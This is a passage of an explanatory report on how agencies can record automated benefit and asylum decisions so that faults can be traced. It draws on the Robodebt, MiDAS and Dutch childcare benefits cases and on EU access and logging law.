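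Organisations also need a common vocabulary to exchange such records. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a letter. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a program.

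In Ruth's case, the wages file and the demand are entities, the comparison of wages with the limit is an activity, and the tax office, the program and Daniel are agents. The record would state that Daniel acted on behalf of the head of the agency, who keeps some responsibility for his work. In PROV, a "plan" is the set of steps an agent intends to follow, and the version of the business rule would count as one. A corrected wages figure would be a new entity, so the £2,400 the agency acted on would stay on record.

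PROV also distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. Daniel worked from a case file that contained Ruth's payslips, but the demand did not derive from them. The standard does not specify when one thing derives from another, so whoever designs the record has to decide. A careless design would list the payslips as evidence for the demand. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) offers some protection, because it has engineers first list the explanations people will need and then check that the provenance contains the details for each.

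Data trails seldom show why an agency bought a system or what it asked for. Cobbe and colleagues cover these earlier steps in their "reviewability" framework. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts generally consider whether the process was proper rather than whether the outcome was right. They divide the process into four stages and suggest records for each.

| Stage | Records to consider |
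|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, minutes, consultants' reports, impact assessments, contracts, and any right to audit suppliers |
| Model building | The origin of the training data, choices made in preparing it, training settings and test results |
| Decision-making | Inputs and outputs, what staff saw, what they entered by hand, system versions, and how the agency carried out the decision |
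| Investigation | Audits, the changes that followed them, and what the agency disclosed to whom |

Commissioning records mattered in Michigan, where the request for proposals showed the state had asked for software that could decide cases when claimants did not reply. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of the decision-making stage capture what actually happens, since daily practice tends to differ from the manual. Such records are meant to prevent the mistake senior Australian officials made when they pointed Deloitte to human checks that existed only in policy documents.

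The last proposal is Kroll's principle of traceability. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses the term for more than the link from decision to law that Deloitte found missing in Australia. Under this principle, people should be able to establish how a system worked and how and why its builders created it, and an agency would connect its technical records with the human decisions behind them. For MiDAS, that would mean keeping the logic tree for unanswered questionnaires, the name of whoever approved it, and Stephen Geskey's advice against it.

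Documenting the link between a step and its stated authority does not show that the step was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) notes that a software development standard defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as requirements and tasks. Robodebt's planners wrongly cited a section of the Act as authority for averaging. A register of links would have included that section, but the planners would have found it much harder to write a note explaining why it applied.

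### Ruth's demand as a record

The following record, with invented reference numbers and dates, combines these ideas for the demand that Daniel approved.

| Item | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Decision | Recover £300 of housing supplement for October, issued on 4 December at 10:41 |
| Wages | £2,400, from the tax office's field "payments dated 1 to 31 October", received on 20 November at 02:10 |
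| Supplement paid | £300, from the agency's payment ledger, read on 4 December at 02:00 |
| Business rule | Rule 14, version 3, in use since 1 July: "if wages exceed £1,500, recover the month's payment" |
| Legal basis | Section 6 of the statute (the limit), section 9 (the agency "may" recover) and paragraph 22 of the policy guide, with the text and dates of each version |
| Program | Release 5.2, with the limit set at £1,500 |
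| Risk score | 0.81 from selection model 2.4, mainly because recorded wages had doubled since September |
| What Daniel saw | £2,400, the limit, the proposed demand, links to two payslips, and buttons to approve the demand or hold it for 14 days |
| What Daniel did | Opened the file at 10:40, opened neither payslip, changed nothing and approved the demand at 10:41 |
| Daniel's reason | "Wages checked" |
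| Notice | The full text, posted on 5 December, with the courier's record of delivery to Ruth's flat on 7 December |

The record has to hold the values themselves as well as links to them, because the linked data can change. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for coordinating clinical care, includes a sample record for a patient's transfer to a nursing facility. The record contains version numbers, timestamps, links to the patient's data and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. One link retrieves the patient's latest result for creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys, so anyone who follows it months later may get a newer result. The hash would reveal that something had changed but could not restore the old figure. Similarly, a link to Ruth's tax record would no longer show the £2,400 if the tax office later corrected that figure.

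The courier's entry proves that the letter reached the flat, but not that Ruth read it. For an online notice, the agency should record separately when it posted the notice, when it alerted the person and when the person first opened it. Before treating claimants' silence as fraud, Michigan could have used such entries to find those who had never seen an accusation.

### Questions that separate the layers

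With this record, an investigator can work backwards from the result. The first step is a replay, which means running the case again with the same data and the same version of the rules.

| Question | Answer in Ruth's case | Where a "no" points |
|---|---|---|
| Does replay repeat the result? | Yes, the program proposes the same demand | An unrecorded input, a different version of the program, or a change someone made by hand |
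| Do the inputs match their source? | Yes, the tax office's file also has £2,400 | An error in copying the data or matching it to a person |
| Does the source measure what the law counts? | No, it dates wages by payment and the statute counts when the work was done | The use of the data |
| Does the code match the business rule? | Yes, both use £1,500 | The code |
| Does the rule match the policy, and the policy the law in force that day? | No, the statute uses "may" and the rule always recovers | The business rule or the policy |
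| Could the caseworker depart from the output? | Yes, Daniel could have held the demand and read the payslips | The screen or the procedure |
| Did the notice arrive and give the grounds? | It arrived but left out the wages figure | The notice |

An investigator who stopped at the second question would wrongly conclude that the data was sound, because the agency had copied the tax office's figure exactly. In the fifth question, "that day" is in October when deciding whether Ruth qualified, but a later amendment might govern how the agency recovers the money in December.

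A replay that repeats the result shows that the program behaved consistently, but the result may still be wrong. Replaying a Robodebt debt would produce the same unlawful average, and replaying Nathan Gazza's case in Michigan would produce the same result because MiDAS could not read the store that held his fax. An investigator should therefore compare the inputs on record with everything the agency had received about the person. If the replay gives a different result, the record is missing something, and the investigator should find out what before drawing conclusions from the rest of it.

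Replay also helps with the but-for test. If the investigator changes the wages to £1,329 and nothing else, the program proposes no demand. Where two faults might each have been enough to cause the demand, the investigator has to try combinations. Three suspected faults take eight runs and ten take 1,024, which is little work for a computer.

### Law written as code

Comparing a business rule with a statute takes legal judgement, as Deloitte found when it had to match 368 rules largely by hand. Some governments and researchers try to make this comparison easier by writing the law in a form that a computer can run.

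OpenFisca, a free software platform, lets a government write tax and benefit rules as a program. Each rate or limit carries the date on which it took effect. In Ruth's scheme, the program would hold £1,300 up to 30 June and £1,500 from 1 July. A calculation for October would use £1,500 whenever anyone ran it, which would prevent the error of leaving the old limit in the code.

In Catala, a programming language developed at the French research institute Inria, the programmer writes the code for each legal provision directly below its text, so a lawyer and a programmer can check the two together. The language also lets them state a general rule first and add exceptions later, as statutes usually do. If parliament changed "must" to "may" in a provision, the code to review would be directly below it.

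These methods work best for calculations. The programmer still has to interpret the statute, and the code can correctly implement a wrong interpretation. The result can also be wrong if the agency fills a variable called "wages earned in the month" with wages *paid* in the month. Code can't exercise the discretion in Ruth's statute either. It can only report that the agency may recover £300 and pass the decision to a person.

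### Checking the record itself

A record can have every box filled in and still be useless or false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, distinguishes between a record's form, its usefulness, its truth and the correctness of the decision. A program can check whether a record has the required structure and whether its parts agree, but only a reader can judge whether its answers are specific enough to explain, repeat or challenge the decision. Nobody can establish from the record alone whether it is true. A wrong decision can still have an honest record, which allows a reviewer to find the mistake.

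To illustrate the limits of automatic checks, Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with one defect. A check of their basic structure caught all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which had faults such as an empty answer or a rule that relied on evidence the record did not list. Brandes chose the defects, so the numbers do not predict how well an agency's checks would perform.

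Brandes also looked at 25 real statements from online platforms giving reasons for restricting content or an account. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so another reader might count differently. Daniel's "wages checked" has the same weakness as those 18 statements. It fills the box but leaves out which wages he checked and what he checked them against.

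Reasons written down after a complaint may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell them from excuses. One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

Someone may also alter the record later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that makes such changes detectable. The system calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changed "opened neither payslip" to "opened both payslips", an auditor who recalculated the hashes would find that the entry's recorded hash no longer matched its contents.

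A person who controls the whole log could still rewrite every entry from that point on, or remove the newest ones. The agency can make this harder by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside body, which keeps its own copy. Brandes stresses that even an intact log may be incomplete or contain entries that were false from the start. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

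### How long to keep it

Singh and colleagues ask how long organisations should keep provenance data but do not give a period. The public cases suggest keeping it for years, since both MiDAS and Robodebt reached back five years or more.

An agency should keep a record for as long as it can still collect the debt or the person can still challenge it, even if the law sets a shorter minimum. A fixed period that starts on the day of the decision will fail people who never received the notice and learn of the debt only when money is taken from their wages. The agency should keep the release of the program used in the decision for the same period, along with a machine that can run it, because stored inputs are of limited use for a replay without both.

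### When a language model summarises the case

Replay becomes less reliable when a language model drafts or summarises part of the file. The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two such tools. The first answers caseworkers' questions from the department's country policy documents, and the department finished rolling it out in July 2025. The second summarises asylum interview transcripts and followed in April 2026. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026).

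The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both the summary tool and the search tool as aids for decision-makers. In *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), reported that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, another written answer, reports that the summary pilot covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

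Technical specialists reviewed the accuracy of every summary in that pilot. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that about 9% were so inaccurate or incomplete that the department had to exclude them. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of what caseworkers do with a bad summary.

Norris (2026) told parliament in a later answer that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen object that the tools can omit facts relevant to the decision. Even if Norris is right, a caseworker who relies on the summary may then decide without those facts. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools may breach its duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality.

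Suppose an applicant described two arrests in an interview, but the refusal letter mentions only one. An investigator who has the interview transcript but not the automated summary given to the caseworker would conclude that the caseworker overlooked the second arrest. The summary could show that the software left it out.

| What the records show | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The audio has two arrests and the transcript has one | The transcription |
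| The transcript has two and the summary has one | The model or its instructions, and perhaps the caseworker, if the procedure required reading the transcript |
| The summary has two and the letter has one | The caseworker, or a tool that drafted the letter |
| The letter doubts the second arrest because of an outdated policy note | The search tool, or whoever should have updated its documents |

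To fill in this table, an agency has to keep the source document, the exact prompt, the documents the search tool retrieved, and the text the caseworker saw, along with any edits. Ojewale and colleagues would also record the model version, the settings that control how it generates text, any filters on its output, and who approved each change. The model's name is not enough, because a supplier may update the model without changing its name.

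The output is the most important item because it may be impossible to reproduce. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different summary the next day. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old version. Rerunning the prompt is still a useful test of the tool. If 30 of 100 new summaries leave out the second arrest, the tool has a serious tendency to omit such facts. If none do, the original summary may still have left it out, and only the stored copy can show whether it did.

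### Privacy, surveillance and cost

A record detailed enough to locate a fault contains a great deal about the claimant. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such a record could do harm if it leaked, and that police or surveillance agencies might want it. Thousands of employees could once read the Dutch fraud register without leaving a trace, so a decision record needs its own access log. The agency should also prevent the programs that select cases from reading old records, because a risk score kept for investigators could otherwise become another label on the claimant.

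Privacy can conflict with a tamper-evident log, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep only hashes in the chain and store the personal details separately, so that the agency can delete them when the retention period ends. Anyone could work out a short value such as "£2,400" by hashing likely amounts and comparing the results, so the system should add a secret random number to each value before hashing it.

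The record also puts Daniel under surveillance, because it includes the time of his every click. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log that captured every edit would reveal these changes, but not whether staff had entered a convenient figure from the start.

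The respondents came from many industries and described their own workplaces, so the percentages may not apply to benefits agencies. But the problem is likely to arise wherever managers also use the records to judge performance. An agency could reduce it by using detailed click records only to investigate errors and complaints.

Storage probably costs less than staff time. If a record takes up 200 kilobytes, a million decisions a year need 200 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If staff spend one minute writing a reason for each of those decisions, they spend almost 16,700 hours a year, or about 830 hours if they write reasons only for the 5% of decisions that go against the claimant. Observed provenance is an exception, because recording every data flow can produce enormous volumes of data.

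Investigators may also be unable to find what they need if there are too many records. Cobbe and colleagues recommend choosing records to suit the people who will have to use them, and warn against keeping everything.

Partial records can point to the wrong layer, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Computers automatically record what people do at screens, but not a manager's remark in a meeting that the team must clear 60 files a day. An agency that keeps only what is easy to capture will have a precise account of Daniel's one minute and no record of the target, so he will seem more at fault than the manager. More click data would make this worse. The remedy is to record decisions about targets, rules and screens as carefully as decisions about claimants, including who made them and what advice they had.

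### Whether records shorten investigations

Supporters of these proposals expect good records to make investigations easier, but they have done little to measure whether this happens. Singh and colleagues describe potential benefits, and Cobbe and colleagues call for research on putting their framework into practice. Ojewale and colleagues built working software but illustrated its value with two invented incidents, one at a bank and one at a health system. In the bank example, they accept that investigators would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why a customer got bad advice.

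The closest thing to a test comes from software engineering. *Brain API* (2026) compares its own decision records with the ordinary logs of a program that admits or rejects requests. The researchers could answer all six of the paper's review questions from the decision records, but only two from the logs. They could also work out the decision again from the record alone in all ten cases. This supports the claim that reviewers can answer more questions from a purpose-built record, but the researchers did not measure how long an investigation took. Their test also involved no caseworkers and no law.

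The public cases offer indirect evidence. Presumably, a single record for each decision would have helped PwC piece together Dutch files faster and Australian staff explain a penalty faster. In Michigan, the MiDAS log supported an examiner's statement that he had decided Michelle Davison's case himself. These examples show that records affect which questions an investigator can answer, but not how many hours a better record would save or whether it would save more time than it takes to keep.

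An agency could run a controlled trial to find out whether the full record helps investigators trace faults faster. It would plant known faults in a set of test cases, give some investigators the full record and others the usual file, and time both groups. It should also count how often each group blamed the wrong layer, because a partial record might lead investigators to a wrong answer sooner.

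## Whether the people affected can see the record

A record that shows where a decision went wrong does not help a claimant who cannot obtain it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, many of the parents whom officials treated as fraudsters have spent years asking for their files to find out why.

### From blacked-out pages to a standard file

On 11 November 2019 a group of parents went to a tax office in Rotterdam and asked for their files. An MP recalled in a March 2026 debate in the Dutch lower house that Menno Snel, then state secretary for finance, had promised to send the files within a month (Tweede Kamer, *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*). Nineteen parents received files in December 2019, some with page after page blacked out.

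The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that staff had mainly blacked out personal data, confidential information about third parties and the names of employees. The longest blacked-out passages came from a tax audit of a childcare provider and from a database search that listed many people, with only one line about the parent. The ministry had good reason to protect other people's details. But the benefits department had investigated some parents only because it suspected their childcare provider. Because the ministry held back documents about its checks on providers, those parents could read about the investigation but could not see all the evidence behind it.

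Other evidence no longer existed. In June 2020 an employee asked the archive for an appeal file from 2012 and learned that it had been among thousands sent for destruction. According to internal notes in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortijdige vernietiging beroepsdossiers* (2020), about 9,000 files were destroyed too early, mostly from 2009 to 2012. The archive had kept them for seven years, the period for tax appeals, instead of the twelve that applied to benefits. Officials ordered the destruction of the largest batch on 5 November 2019, six days before the parents went to Rotterdam.

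Despite the suspicious-looking timing, the inspectorate that supervises government archives attributes the loss to mistakes in applying retention periods and carrying out the destruction procedure, and to the department's failure to keep track of what it had (Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed, *De informatiehuishouding van Toeslagen*, 2021).

The department could still retrieve applications and its own decisions from its computers. It had kept most court correspondence, its written defences and its pleadings only on paper, so it could not fully reconstruct what it had told the judges. A parent who had submitted evidence during an appeal might no longer be able to prove they had done so. Officials proposed giving such parents the benefit of the doubt if their account fitted the remaining records. They rejected the more generous rule of accepting every claim the department could not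 disprove.

The inspectorate also found that the department did not keep a separate file for each parent. The department had designed its main systems to run its own operations, and once a case needed manual work, staff saved documents wherever they chose. To assemble one parent's information, an employee might have to search at least eleven places, including network drives, mailboxes and paper folders. At first this took about 400 hours per parent, partly because staff had to black out details. Management had received a critical report on the department's record-keeping in 2015 and had hardly acted on it.

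Since 2020 a separate recovery office has reassessed parents' cases and paid compensation. It first planned to give parents everything the authorities held about them, known as the "personal file". In March 2024, 4,966 requests were still outstanding, and the Ministerie van Financiën warned that parents who insisted on the full version might wait several years. It added that the personal file contained a lot of technical and irrelevant material and often did not show why a parent had suffered harm.

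The office now offers a "parent file" instead. Eerenberg (2026), a state secretary for finance, described it in a written answer as a standard set of 35 items, to which parents can ask the office to add relevant documents. Lawyers and a parents' committee helped design it. It is probably more useful to most parents, but the 35 items were chosen in advance, and the office needs the file mainly to decide whether a parent qualifies for compensation. A parent who wants to know which office made the first mistake may need a document outside the standard set.

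### A sealed store that searches missed

In April 2026 the government disclosed that the tax administration had rediscovered a sealed store of at least 64 million unsorted files (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2026). Staff had not searched it when they gathered information for the parliamentary inquiries into the affair or about the fraud register. The government later referred to about 25 million files.

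BDO (2026), a firm that reconstructed the store's history for the ministry, traced the store to a conflict between two legal duties. Privacy law required the tax administration to clear out old data, which it had fallen behind in doing, but archive law did not allow it to destroy documents that nobody had assessed. In 2019 it moved old files from shared network drives into a store that ordinary staff could not open. It selected the files by criteria such as age, without reading them, and planned to sort them later, but it did little of the sorting.

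The software left a small web page in place of each file, with a link for requesting the original. The staff who later collected documents for parliament searched for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, so they missed the web pages. Employees had kept documents about parents on network drives, so parents' own files may have gaps for the same reason.

This account makes an innocent oversight plausible. But BDO also found that employees had asked several times whether the searches covered the store, and it found no record of an answer. No one searched another protected collection either. It held the mailboxes and network files of 1,020 employees, and the tax administration had secured it in May 2020 in case prosecutors needed evidence.

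Whether anyone deliberately hid documents now requires further investigation. Ministerie van Financiën's *Datakluis* (2026) announced an external committee that July. Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026) reports that two organisations representing hundreds of parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint in August. The alleged offence, misappropriating evidence while in office, carries up to four and a half years in prison.

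The cabinet has accepted that the store may contain documents it should have given to the parliamentary inquiries, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). The state secretary declined to report his own officials to the police while it was unclear whether they had withheld anything on purpose, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). The inquiry that blamed all three branches of the state in 2024 therefore reached its conclusions without this material, and nobody yet knows whether the material would have changed them.

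### The documents behind the intent label

Parents particularly want to know whether they were given the "intent or gross negligence" label, which could disqualify them from an affordable payment plan, and what the label was based on. The parent file includes a yes-or-no answer to the first question.

Under an internal working agreement, the unit that searched for the label did not pass the supporting documents to the recovery office, which therefore could not give them to parents. A lawyer's request for the documents prompted a draft memo in February 2024, Dienst Toeslagen's *Onderliggende stukken O/GS* (2024), which questioned whether this was legally defensible. The issue was still unresolved on 18 September 2025, when a new version, Dienst Toeslagen's *Onderliggende stukken O/GS* (2025), described the agreement as conflicting with the legal duty to provide the documents behind a decision.

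The memo became public through a freedom of information request. In January 2026, Hakkenes reported in the newspaper *Trouw* that officials had knowingly broken the law (*Toeslagenouders opnieuw slachtoffer*). He quoted the memo's warning that the practice was "not tenable on appeal". Ymre Schuurmans, a law professor at Leiden, told him that she knew of no other public body that deliberately and systematically withheld documents.

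The government denied that anyone had done so deliberately. Its spokesperson told de Kruif that the memo had never reached Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation, and that the practice had been found lawful in internal discussions (*Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*). Palmen and Eerenberg then gave parliament three main arguments.

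They described the memo as an unfinished discussion paper that had led to no decision. This is a weak defence, because the memo described an existing practice, which could be unlawful whether or not managers approved the memo.

Palmen also argued that the agreement dated from the early days of the recovery operation and that the parent file had soon replaced it. But the office had formally adopted the new approach in October 2023, almost two years before the memo described the agreement as current. The old agreement would matter little if parents could get the documents by asking, but the parents' lawyers told de Kruif that they still did not receive them even when they explicitly asked.

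The third argument is better. The system records "no" unless someone decides otherwise, so a parent without the label may have no supporting documents to see. Palmen said that in such cases the courts generally accept a clear account of how the agency searched. An agency that finds nothing can still show the person where it looked.

The evidence supports the claim that some officials knew of the legal problem for at least 19 months while the practice continued. It is weaker evidence that anyone wanted to conceal wrongdoing, and Palmen did admit that documents were not provided properly in every case. A parent with the label who is told only "yes" cannot tell where the fault arose. The label could have come from a caseworker's judgement, a misread tick in the fraud register or the automatic €3,000 threshold, and each would point to a different layer.

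### The dispute over 20,000 compensated parents

Missing records can also lead an agency to accept a mistaken claim. On 15 June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute largely concerns old letters.

If a childcare provider sent no annual statement, or its figures differed significantly from the parent's claim, the benefits department asked the parent for evidence. If the parent didn't answer, it sent a reminder and then a "stop letter". Years later, many parents told the recovery office that they had never received any letters. The office had no copies, so it took their word. Some of its staff doubted that so many letters could have gone missing, but it kept the policy. In the summer of 2024, the office learned of a database that recorded letters sent and replies received.

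Palmen (2026) rejected the figure of 20,000 in a written answer to parliament the following month. She argued that the mailing records show only that the department sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent responded. But in the same answer she described the database as also covering replies. Government auditors looked up the entries for both letters and replies for 130 parents, and found signs that the process was standardised and the records consistent.

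Palmen also reports that 87% of parents replied to the request or the reminder between 2007 and 2018, and considers it unlikely that the department lost replies on a large scale. This counts against a parent's claim that every letter disappeared, but it does not prove that a particular parent never replied. Some parents had taken their documents to a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them correctly, and others may have replied after the department had closed the year.

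Her strongest argument is that a wrongly recorded failure to reply was never enough by itself for compensation. It was one of several circumstances that could show the department had been biased against a parent. A parent whose letters did arrive may still have suffered from other biased treatment, the harsh repayment rules or an unjustified intent label.

To count the wrong payments, an investigator would need to know why the office compensated each parent. The office did not systematically record this for each benefit year because it was trying to work quickly and had not foreseen that anyone would need the reasons. It can say only that about 34,000 parents qualified because of institutional bias in at least one year. If all of *NRC*'s 20,000 were in that group, they would make up 59% of it, but the database cannot show how many also had another valid reason.

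Palmen refuses to reassess everyone because she considers it impractical and expects it to cause great distress, so the figure remains neither proved nor disproved. The office was set up to correct badly documented decisions, but it did not document the reasons for its own decisions. The destroyed appeal files put parents with a good claim at risk of losing for lack of proof, and the missing letters may have allowed others to win without a good claim.

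### What the law lets a person see

European law gives people several ways to obtain a record or an explanation. The broadest is the right of access under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A person can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, and can ask what it uses the data for and who receives it. If the data came from elsewhere, they can also ask for any available information about the source. The organisation must normally respond within a month, but can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. Member states may restrict the right in areas such as tax and social security.

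If Ruth's agency were subject to the GDPR, this right should let her see the £2,400 wages figure, its source (the tax office), her risk score and any label. It would not necessarily let her see the business rule, since a rule that applies to everyone is not her personal data. The Dutch personal files also show that a person can receive a lot of data and still not learn what went wrong.

Article 22 generally bars organisations from using automated means alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, unless a contract requires it, the person has explicitly agreed or a law allows it with suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An agency could try to avoid both articles by having a caseworker approve whatever the program proposes.

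In its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to avoid explaining a score by saying that someone else made the decision. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, she might get an explanation from neither company, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender would not know how the score worked.

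A benefits agency's risk score could count as a decision by the same reasoning. That argument is harder to make for the Dutch model, because reviewers decided without seeing its scores. It is strongest for new applicants, whose payments stopped as soon as the model selected them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court explained what information a person should receive. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the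 company's interest against the person's.

Telling someone how different data would have changed the result is close to applying the but-for test. But an agency can do this only if it can still replay the case, and the Dutch department cannot replay its model's selections.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even if a person made the final decision.

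However, the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The definition would probably cover a model like the Dutch one, which learned from examples, but it would not cover a program that only compares Ruth's wages with a limit. Michigan's fraud findings and Australia's averaged debts came from similarly simple rules, so a right limited to AI would have missed much of the harm there.

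A person who appeals may obtain more of the record. Article 8:42 of the Dutch administrative law act requires an agency to send the court the documents relating to the case. These can include a caseworker's notes or the evidence behind a label, but the agency first has to find the documents and recognise that they are relevant. The person also gets them only after having had to decide whether to appeal.

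| Route | Layers it can expose | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Access to personal data | Data, scores and labels | Business rules, and the reasons for a policy |
| Explanation of an automated decision, as interpreted in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The code's use of a person's data, and the effect of a score | What staff did afterwards, and whether the rule is lawful |
| Explanation under the AI Act | The role of an AI model and the main elements of the decision | Faults in simple rule-based programs, and in the original data |
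| Disclosure in court | Staff notes, evidence and the legal basis of the decision | Documents the agency lost, overlooked or considered irrelevant |

None of these routes would easily reveal that an agency treats one group worse than another. A parent's own file might contain their nationality, but only a comparison with other parents' files would show that the model selected foreigners more often. Freedom of information laws can help reveal such patterns. They can also give access to internal policy, as the memo on the intent label shows, but they usually provide little that explains one person's case.

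### A notice that lets someone find the fault

Most people will never use these rights, so the decision notice has to give them much of the information they need. To find a fault without a lawyer, a person needs enough information to redo the decision by hand. Ruth's notice gave only the sum and the due date. A better notice would contain the following.

| What the notice should contain | Ruth's notice | What she could discover |
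|---|---|---|
| The facts used, their source and what they measure | Wages of £2,400, from tax office records of payments on 1 and 29 October | The first payment was for work done in September |
| The wording of the law in force at the time | Wages count in the month when the work was done, and the limit was £1,500 | The agency counted the wrong wages |
| The calculation | £2,400 is more than £1,500, so the agency is reclaiming £300 | Whether the program used an old limit |
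| Any choice the law allowed, and the reason for the agency's choice | The agency "may" recover the money, followed by its reason | Nobody considered leaving the money with her |
| What the program did, what a person did and which documents that person read | A program proposed the demand, and a caseworker approved it using the wages figure alone | The caseworker never opened her payslips |
| What would change the result | Wages below £1,500 | Which fact she needs to prove |
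| How to correct a mistake | A telephone number, a deadline and a promise not to collect during the review | How to stop the agency from taking the money |

The notice must quote the statute as well as the agency's guide. The guide in Ruth's case counts wages "received in the month", so if she checked her payments against the guide alone, she would conclude that £2,400 was correct. The notice must also state the accusation plainly, unlike Michigan's fraud questionnaires, which never used the word "fraud".

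A person can sometimes find an error without knowing the law. If Australia's Robodebt notices had disclosed the unlawful income averaging, a recipient who had worked for only half the year would have seen at once that the figures were wrong.

Whether people would read such a notice is a separate question. *Verzoek Persoonlijk Dossier* (van der Grient, 2023), a small study by the research firm Motivaction, provides evidence from readers of an earlier version of the parents' files, known as the recovery file. Researchers telephoned nine parents in January 2023. Five were supposed to have received only the file, and four had also received a summary and a reading guide.

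Four of the nine parents had not read their file. One had let the download link expire, and another had never received the file. Those who had looked at it were often overwhelmed by its length, which one parent put at about 500 pages. Another found the same letter about twenty times. One said the file contained only documents they had sent in themselves, which were easy to read but explained nothing. Seven of the nine still wanted their full personal file, some because they no longer trusted the authorities to choose what to include.

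None of the four parents who had received a summary had read it, though one had read the guide. The researchers suspected that parents did not always realise which document was the summary. Nine people from a list the recovery office supplied cannot represent all parents. The researchers also asked for opinions and did not test whether anyone could find a mistake. But the results are a good reason to print the figures and calculation on the first page of the decision, instead of in a summary at the front of a 500-page file.

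## What the law makes agencies record, and what audits find

An agency can print its figures and calculation on a notice only if it has kept them. Legal logging duties require an agency to record what its system did in each case, while publication duties require it to tell the public that the system exists and roughly how it works. An investigator tracing Ruth's demand would need the log, because a published description might explain that a program compares wages with a limit, but not that it used £2,400 in her case.

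### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A benefits agency and its supplier therefore have to decide whether to log the wages figure, the version of the rules or the screen the caseworker saw.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, suppliers must also keep the logs they control, and must keep their technical documents for ten years after the system goes on sale.

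Six months is short for benefit debts, which agencies may pursue for years. If the agency deleted Ruth's log as soon as the Act allowed, the record of her December demand would disappear in June. An agency that pursues old debts would struggle to argue that six months suits its purpose, but under the Act the agency makes that judgement first.

Article 26 gives claimants no right to see the logs. The agency must tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them, and it must cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act. Equality and data protection bodies can ask those authorities for documents, which the authorities must obtain from the agency or supplier where necessary. Such a body could use the documents to look for a pattern across many files, such as the effect of the Dutch citizenship indicator.

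Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its supplier has not registered. This duty to publish has more force than most because an agency that ignores it loses the right to run the system.

### A later start for public authorities

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes public benefits. In it, the lawmakers explain that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

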